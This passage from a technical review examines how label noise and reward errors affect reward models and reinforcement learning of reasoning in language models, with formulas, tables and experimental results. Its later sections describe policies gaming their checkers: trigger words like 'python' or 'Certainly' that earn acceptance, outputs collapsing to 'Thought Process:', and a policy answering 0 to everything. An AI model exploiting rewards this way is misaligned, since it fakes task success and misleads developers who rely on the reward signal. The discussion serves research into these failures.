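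Reducing a shared bias requires changing what people judge or how they judge it. Skywork's instructions for each pair and its checks with outside tools seem to have helped. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted, its earlier eight-billion-parameter reward model scored 49.3%, while the new version, built on the same language model, scored 86.5%. The amount of data also changed, but adding uncurated data had brought little improvement in general.

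### Dropping or down-weighting slight preferences

A simpler rule is to keep only strong preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does this because people who expressed a slight preference rarely repeated it when asked again. The rule kept 291 of the 673 pairs with a preference either way.

Discarding uncertain labels is reasonable for a test set, where they can only add noise to the result. In training, it also discards useful information, because the model can learn from a slight preference that two scores should be close. DeepSeek's filter for R1 had the same drawback.

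Dropping slight preferences also assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. In HelpSteer3, one company supplied the raters for the English subsets and another for the other languages. Most of the English ratings cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while the multilingual ones cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual questions were easier. If training explains the difference, dropping slight preferences would remove more of the multilingual data without making the rest more reliable.

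Wang and colleagues instead multiplied each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by the strength of the preference, so a slight preference counts a third as much as the strongest kind. They chose this method because it had worked better than the ordinary loss in their team's earlier tests. It keeps the close pairs, but it still gives the most weight to raters who tend to choose extreme ratings.

### Losses that expect some wrong labels

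If the developer knows the flip rate, the Bradley-Terry loss can include it. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the preferred completion minus the score of the other one. Then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big[(1-e)\,\sigma(\Delta) + e\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the probability of the observed label, including the chance that it flipped. With the correct $e$ and enough data, the fitted gap in the earlier example is 2.20 again instead of 0.85. The loss also limits the influence of labels that look absurd to the model. The next table shows how strongly one label pushes the two scores apart when $e = 0.2$:

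| Current score gap in favour of the label | Push, ordinary loss | Push, loss with flips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The labels that contradict the model most have the greatest effect under the ordinary loss, but almost no effect under the modified loss. This helps if the label is a mistake, but does harm if the model has already learned to favour long answers and the label comes from the one expert who noticed the error.

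Overestimating the flip rate can also push the scores apart without limit. If the true rate is 10% and the true preference probability is $p = 0.9$, the observed share of labels favoring the preferred response is 0.82. If the loss is set for a 25% flip rate, the predicted share can't exceed 0.75, so widening the score gap always reduces the loss.

The evidence from language models is thin. Xie and colleagues clearly improved their reward model with a related idea, softening suspicious step labels, but those labels came from sampled continuations instead of people. Liu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Sun and colleagues in which a reward model trained as a simple classifier did better than the Bradley-Terry model when labels were noisy. Liu and colleagues also compared several published variants of their older 27-billion-parameter reward model, and every variant with a modified loss had a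 lower average score than the original. Most of those changes were not designed for flipped labels, and the comparison covers a single family of models, but Skywork gained much more from better labels than from a different loss.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

A single flip rate assigns the same error rate to careful and careless specialists. When the data records who made each choice, the model can learn a separate reliability for each person. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) models the probability that rater $k$ prefers A as $\sigma\big(\alpha_k (r_A - r_B)\big)$ and estimates the trust value $\alpha_k$ together with the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$. A large positive trust value means the rater follows the scores closely, and a value near zero means the choices are almost random. A negative value means the rater tends to choose the worse option,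 so the model learns from the opposite of each choice.

Several methods apply similar ideas to language models. According to Hosseini and colleagues, RE-PO estimates how reliable each annotator is and whether each label is correct, RGPO makes smaller policy updates when reliable annotators disagree, and RAPL weights individual judgements. Robust DPO assumes that labels are flipped at random and corrects the training objective for this.

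Identifying bad raters may improve expert labels only a little, since differences in leniency among HealthBench's physicians explained very little of the variation in their verdicts. It should matter more in large projects with thousands of workers, but even there a developer can use hidden test questions, as OpenAI did for PRM800K.

Hosseini and colleagues tested their method on simulated robot control, using simulated raters with known faults. On four tasks where some raters were noisy or always chose the worse behaviour, the method learned good policies, while a standard method that trusted all raters equally failed badly. When raters were systematically wrong, Hosseini's method also did better than methods that look for bad labels one at a time. Few people hired to judge mathematics would deliberately choose the worse solution, so this advantage may not carry over.

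The method also depends on most raters being reliable. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the data alone can't determine which solution is right. In artificial tests where most raters were reliable, training found the correct solution about 99% of the time.

With human judges, that condition can fail even when no one is malicious. If most raters prefer long solutions, the model gives them high trust values and treats the few who check the algebra as unreliable. It also treats a minority with a different but legitimate taste as unreliable, and if their choices are consistently opposed to the majority's, it reverses their labels.

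## How much error in the reward reasoning training tolerates

Every preference model makes mistakes, so the policy receives some wrong rewards. Researchers have mostly used answer checkers to study how wrong rewards affect a policy, because they can corrupt a checker's verdicts by a known amount and still test the trained policy against the correct answers. Their results seem to conflict, since one team found little damage with 40% of the rewards reversed, while another found no safe level of error.

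### Reversed rewards and rewarded phrases

The 40% result comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards for some questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right ones 0. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report the results in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. With rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when none were reversed. At 50%, where the reward contains no information about correctness, the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

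In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded completions for containing typical reasoning phrases, such as "First, I need to". Accuracy rose from 5% to a peak of over 70%. The policy can't have learned much mathematics from this reward, so it must have had most of the ability already. Sahoo, whose formula also counted words like "first", considered such counts easy to game.

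This makes the 40% result less impressive. Correct rewards took the policy about 6 points beyond the level that phrases alone reached, and the partly reversed rewards took it at most 2 points beyond. With 40% errors, the policy therefore kept no more than about a third of what checking the answers added. (This is a rough estimate, because the phrase result is a peak and the others may not be.)

Lv and colleagues also used reasoning phrases to correct a noisy reward model. Such a model gives some good answers low scores, and a bonus for these phrases offset part of this error. The policy then did better on open-ended tasks. However, the bonus ignores what the reasoning contains, so it is a hand-built proxy that can correct a reward model only while the phrases still accompany good reasoning.

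### What random reversals cost

Random flips shrink the gap between the expected rewards for right and wrong answers, just as they shrink a majority among preference labels. If each reward flips with probability $p$, the gap falls from 1 to $1-2p$. At a flip rate of 40%, right answers receive an average reward of 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4, a gap of 0.2.

As with labels, a flip rate of $p$ multiplies the number of samples needed for the same signal-to-noise ratio by $1/(1-2p)^2$, which is 25 when $p$ is 40%. This holds for problems that the policy solves half the time, and the factor is larger for much harder or easier ones.

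| Flip rate | Expected reward gap | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1× |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25× |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

If a checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of the wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of the right ones, the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, analyses when such errors only slow learning and when they reverse it. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the policy improves when the gap is positive, drifts when it is zero and collapses when it is negative. Experiments on writing code were consistent with this, but the type of error also mattered. With a gap of 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without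 errors.

Tolerance also depends on whether an error affects a whole group of completions or only one. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 short programming problems, where the reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. When they reversed every test result for all completions in a group, the final score stayed within 1 point of the error-free 89.0 at flip rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting. At 20%, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

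Reversing single completions lowered the best score more than group-wide reversals did. At a flip rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4, compared with 89.1 for group-wide reversals and 90.0 without errors. Flipping the results of individual tests lowered the best score to 85.4.

Plesner and colleagues explain why group-wide reversals are mild. Reversing all the rewards in a group negates every advantage, so if this happens with probability $p$, it multiplies each completion's average advantage by $1-2p$, which keeps its direction as long as $p$ is below 1/2. If every completion in a group fails and rewards are right-or-wrong, a group-wide reversal still leaves all the rewards equal, so GRPO has nothing to compare. If each completion's reward instead flips independently with probability 10%, a group of eight failures has mixed rewards 57% of the time. When just one of the eight is marked as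 a success, it gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a real success would get if the other seven failed.

Lv and colleagues reversed rewards by question, which is the milder kind of error. A preference model scores each completion separately, so its mistakes can also change the order within a group.

### Wrong answer keys that were partly right

Other experiments seemed to show that some Qwen models hardly need correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, against an answer key of wrong answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by about 24 points. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones.

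Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found many correct answers in the answer key that was meant to contain only wrong ones. The key consisted of answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had rejected. The checker had rejected some correct answers because they were in an unexpected form, and others because the original key listed only one of several valid answers. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers, compared them with the supposedly wrong ones using a program and a GPT-5 judge, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

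After training on this cleaned-up set of wrong answers, the same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than it did after training on correct answers. It did no better than when it was rewarded for putting any answer, right or wrong, in a box. The wrong answers apparently taught it the expected format but nothing useful about mathematics.

The correct answers hidden in the old key explain only part of the earlier optimism. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. If it grew evenly in between, removing the 16.4% of hidden correct answers should have increased the loss by only about 1.5 points. But the gap to training with correct labels on MATH-500 was about 5 points with the old key and 9 with the new one. Other differences between the experiments, or chance, probably explain the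 rest of the difference.

The wrong labels were mistakes that the model itself tended to make, so they were easy to match. The average reward during training was 149% higher than with the correct key. Using random whole numbers as labels did even more harm, lowering accuracy by 6.7 to 27.8 points from its level before training. Most such labels never match any completion, but an accidental match can have a large effect. In a group of 16, the size Zhu and Kang used, a lone match gets an advantage of 3.87.

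Zhu and Kang also tested human errors, using BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries meant to answer them. They corrected a random sample of 600 pairs and found errors in 372, or 62%. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the uncorrected pairs gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. A correction method by Cai and colleagues, designed for unreliable checkers, did not consistently help. In the mathematics experiments, it failed even with the true error rates.

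### Why two teams disagree about 30%

Rahman, Shen and colleagues reached a milder conclusion a few weeks later in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). They trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on up to 2,048 problems in mathematics, science or graph puzzles. For a chosen share of the problems, they replaced the correct answer with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, models trained with up to 30% wrong labels performed about as well as those trained without errors. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels. Performance fell once wrong labels reached 50% for Llama models in the same subjects and for Qwen models on graph puzzles.

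One possible explanation is that errors which change from one attempt to the next average out, while a wrong answer key gives the same wrong reward every time. Zhu and Kang object to the experiments with reversed rewards on these grounds, since real checkers are usually deterministic. Plesner and colleagues did redraw their errors each time the policy returned to a problem. But Rahman and colleagues, like Zhu and Kang, used fixed wrong answers, so this can't explain why their results are milder.

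Some of the answers that Rahman and colleagues used as wrong labels may have been right. To find each wrong answer, they sampled 96 attempts and took the most common answer that their checker rejected. For mathematics and science, the checker was the Math-Verify library, which rejected 61% of right answers when Tao and colleagues tested it on awkward formats. A right answer in an awkward format could easily be the most common rejected one. If 16.4% of these labels were right, as in the key that Zhu and Kang examined, a dataset reported as 70% corrupted would be about 59% corrupted.

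The two teams also describe similar losses differently. If the loss in Zhu and Kang's experiments grew evenly, 30% wrong labels would lower the score by a little over 3 points, which one team could call a measurable penalty and the other could call close to error-free training. Zhu and Kang's scores fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, which makes the damage believable, but their claim that no level is safe is harder to establish when few labels are wrong. The standard error of the difference between two independent results near 80% on MATH-500 is about 2.5 points, more than the 1.5-point loss at 10% wrong labels.

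At 70%, a Qwen model can keep its gains over the starting model and still be well below what correct labels would have achieved. Even Zhu and Kang's entirely wrong answer key left the policy above its starting point when it had one attempt at each problem. When it had several attempts, its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower than before training.

### What the base model already knew

Tolerance for reward error depends heavily on the model's earlier training. *Spurious Rewards* attributes Qwen's gains to reasoning patterns it had learned before reinforcement learning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead proposes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 problems. The paper tests this with newly generated arithmetic problems. Many of the answers were long decimals, so the reward was graded by closeness to the right answer, much like part of Sahoo's formula. With this correct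 reward, the model improved beyond the best of its 16 attempts before training.

Memorised test problems can't explain all the gains from training with inaccurate rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B improved on some logic tasks even with random rewards, but that these rewards did not help Llama on mathematics. The paper attributes the difference to how well a model already fits the task. Zhu and Kang included two competitions held after their model's last update, so it could not have memorised those problems.

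Rahman and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B reached high training rewards faster than Qwen did, and on mathematics it did so almost equally fast with correct and corrupted labels. It was apparently memorising answers. They also used a language model to judge the completions, and it often rated Llama's reasoning as not supporting its answers, even when the answers were right.

To test whether earlier training was responsible, the team trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. Reinforcement learning with 70% wrong labels improved this model, while the standard instruction-tuned version stayed flat or declined. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning without the extra mathematical text was not enough to produce improvement with these labels. This is strong evidence that tolerance depends on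 more than the training algorithm, so we can infer little from one Qwen model about how much error another model tolerates.

### Correcting the answer key during training

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish two kinds of wrong label by their effect on GRPO. An inactive label is a wrong answer that the policy never produces, so every completion gets a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem. An active label is a wrong answer that the policy does produce, so training reinforces it.

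Online Label Refinement (OLR) tries to correct wrong labels by replacing suspicious ones with the policy's most common answer. It replaces a label only if that answer has become more frequent during training and has also been the most common one over the problem's history. This can work because a policy that learns from correctly labelled problems also improves on mislabelled ones, at least at first. In a run with half the labels wrong, more than 90% of the answers OLR selected were right.

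The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which began with an average of 24.8% on six mathematics tests, on 800 problems. The averages after training, in percent, were:

| Wrong labels | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, with OLR | Active, GRPO | Active, with OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
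| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

When half the labels were wrong but inactive, OLR restored accuracy to the level reached with 10% wrong labels. It recovered much less at 70%, and with 90% active wrong labels it only returned the policy to about its starting accuracy. The gains were irregular, larger with 50% active wrong labels than with 30%, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. In a repeat with 4,000 problems and half the labels wrong, OLR added 5.6 points when the wrong labels were inactive and 3.6 when they were active.

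OLR needs answers that a program can count. The most common way to write a proof is not necessarily the best, so a developer couldn't use OLR to correct a preference model's scores for clarity or soundness.

### Errors that the policy can produce at will

A wrong answer in the key affects only one problem, but a response feature that makes the checker accept wrong answers can earn a reward on every problem. The overall error rate may not reveal such a feature.

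Suppose a policy solves 30% of its problems, and 1% of its completions contain a certain phrase, whether they are right or wrong. The checker accepts every completion with the phrase and makes no other errors, so it accepts 1% of wrong answers. If these errors were random, the formula would give a gap of 0.99, and training would need about 2% more samples. But completions with the phrase always earn 1, while the others earn 0.3 on average. Training therefore makes the phrase more common, and eventually the policy can collect the full reward without solving any problems. Larger samples don't prevent this, because they only make the estimate of the phrase's advantage more precise.

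Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks. When the checker accepted any completion containing "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it instead accepted any completion that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how much extra reward the policy gained from a feature that fooled the checker and how often it used that feature before training. The policy did not exploit a feature that fooled the checker only half the time.

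The policy can find such features without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of one policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the language model judging them accepted such openings as correct. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a policy for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, and it learned to answer 0 to everything. On one chemistry problem, it worked out the correct mass of sugar, 68.4 grams, and then gave 0 as its final answer.

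Judging a reward only by the size of the gap can therefore be misleading. In Tao and colleagues' test of awkward answers, the strictest checker rejected so many right answers that its gap was only about 0.10. Their reward model at its lowest threshold had a gap of 0.45, so it would train the policy better if the errors were random. But the strict checker's errors mostly push the policy toward plain formats, whereas the reward model's many false acceptances give the policy far more to exploit, as the collapse on hard-to-verify problems suggests.

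### From answer keys to preference models

A preference model that picks the wrong completion in 30% of pairs affects a policy differently from reversing 30% of the rewards at random. The model's mistakes may fall mostly on near-ties, where a wrong choice does little harm, or mostly on long, confident wrong answers, which a policy can learn to write. The corrupted-key experiments can't distinguish these cases, because their errors never depended on how a solution was written.

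A preference model turns even random mistakes by human judges into consistent errors, because it gives the same completion the same score every time. Sampling more completions therefore does not average these errors away. More labels reduce the effect of random mistakes but not of biases the judges share, so the errors that reach the policy are likely to be ones it can exploit. Training's tolerance for randomly reversed rewards is weak evidence of how well it would tolerate such errors.

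*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) documents one such systematic error in reward models for mathematics. When the researchers removed the question from the input, the reward models chose among solutions almost as well as before. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions hurt performance more, so the models made some use of the question, but they relied mainly on whether the reasoning was consistent. A policy might exploit this by writing a coherent solution to an easier problem.

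In a setup somewhat closer to a preference model, Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a language model judge that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1, compared with 90.0 with real tests. With a four-billion-parameter judge, its best score was 70.4, up from a starting score of 48.7. These were single runs, and the judges differed in how often they were wrong and in which programs they misjudged.

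Measuring a judge's accuracy before training may not help much either, because the policy's completions change during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. Their survey mostly leaves out preference models trained on human feedback, but it describes a test that would suit them. When researchers rephrased the completions of a policy trained on a process reward model, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.
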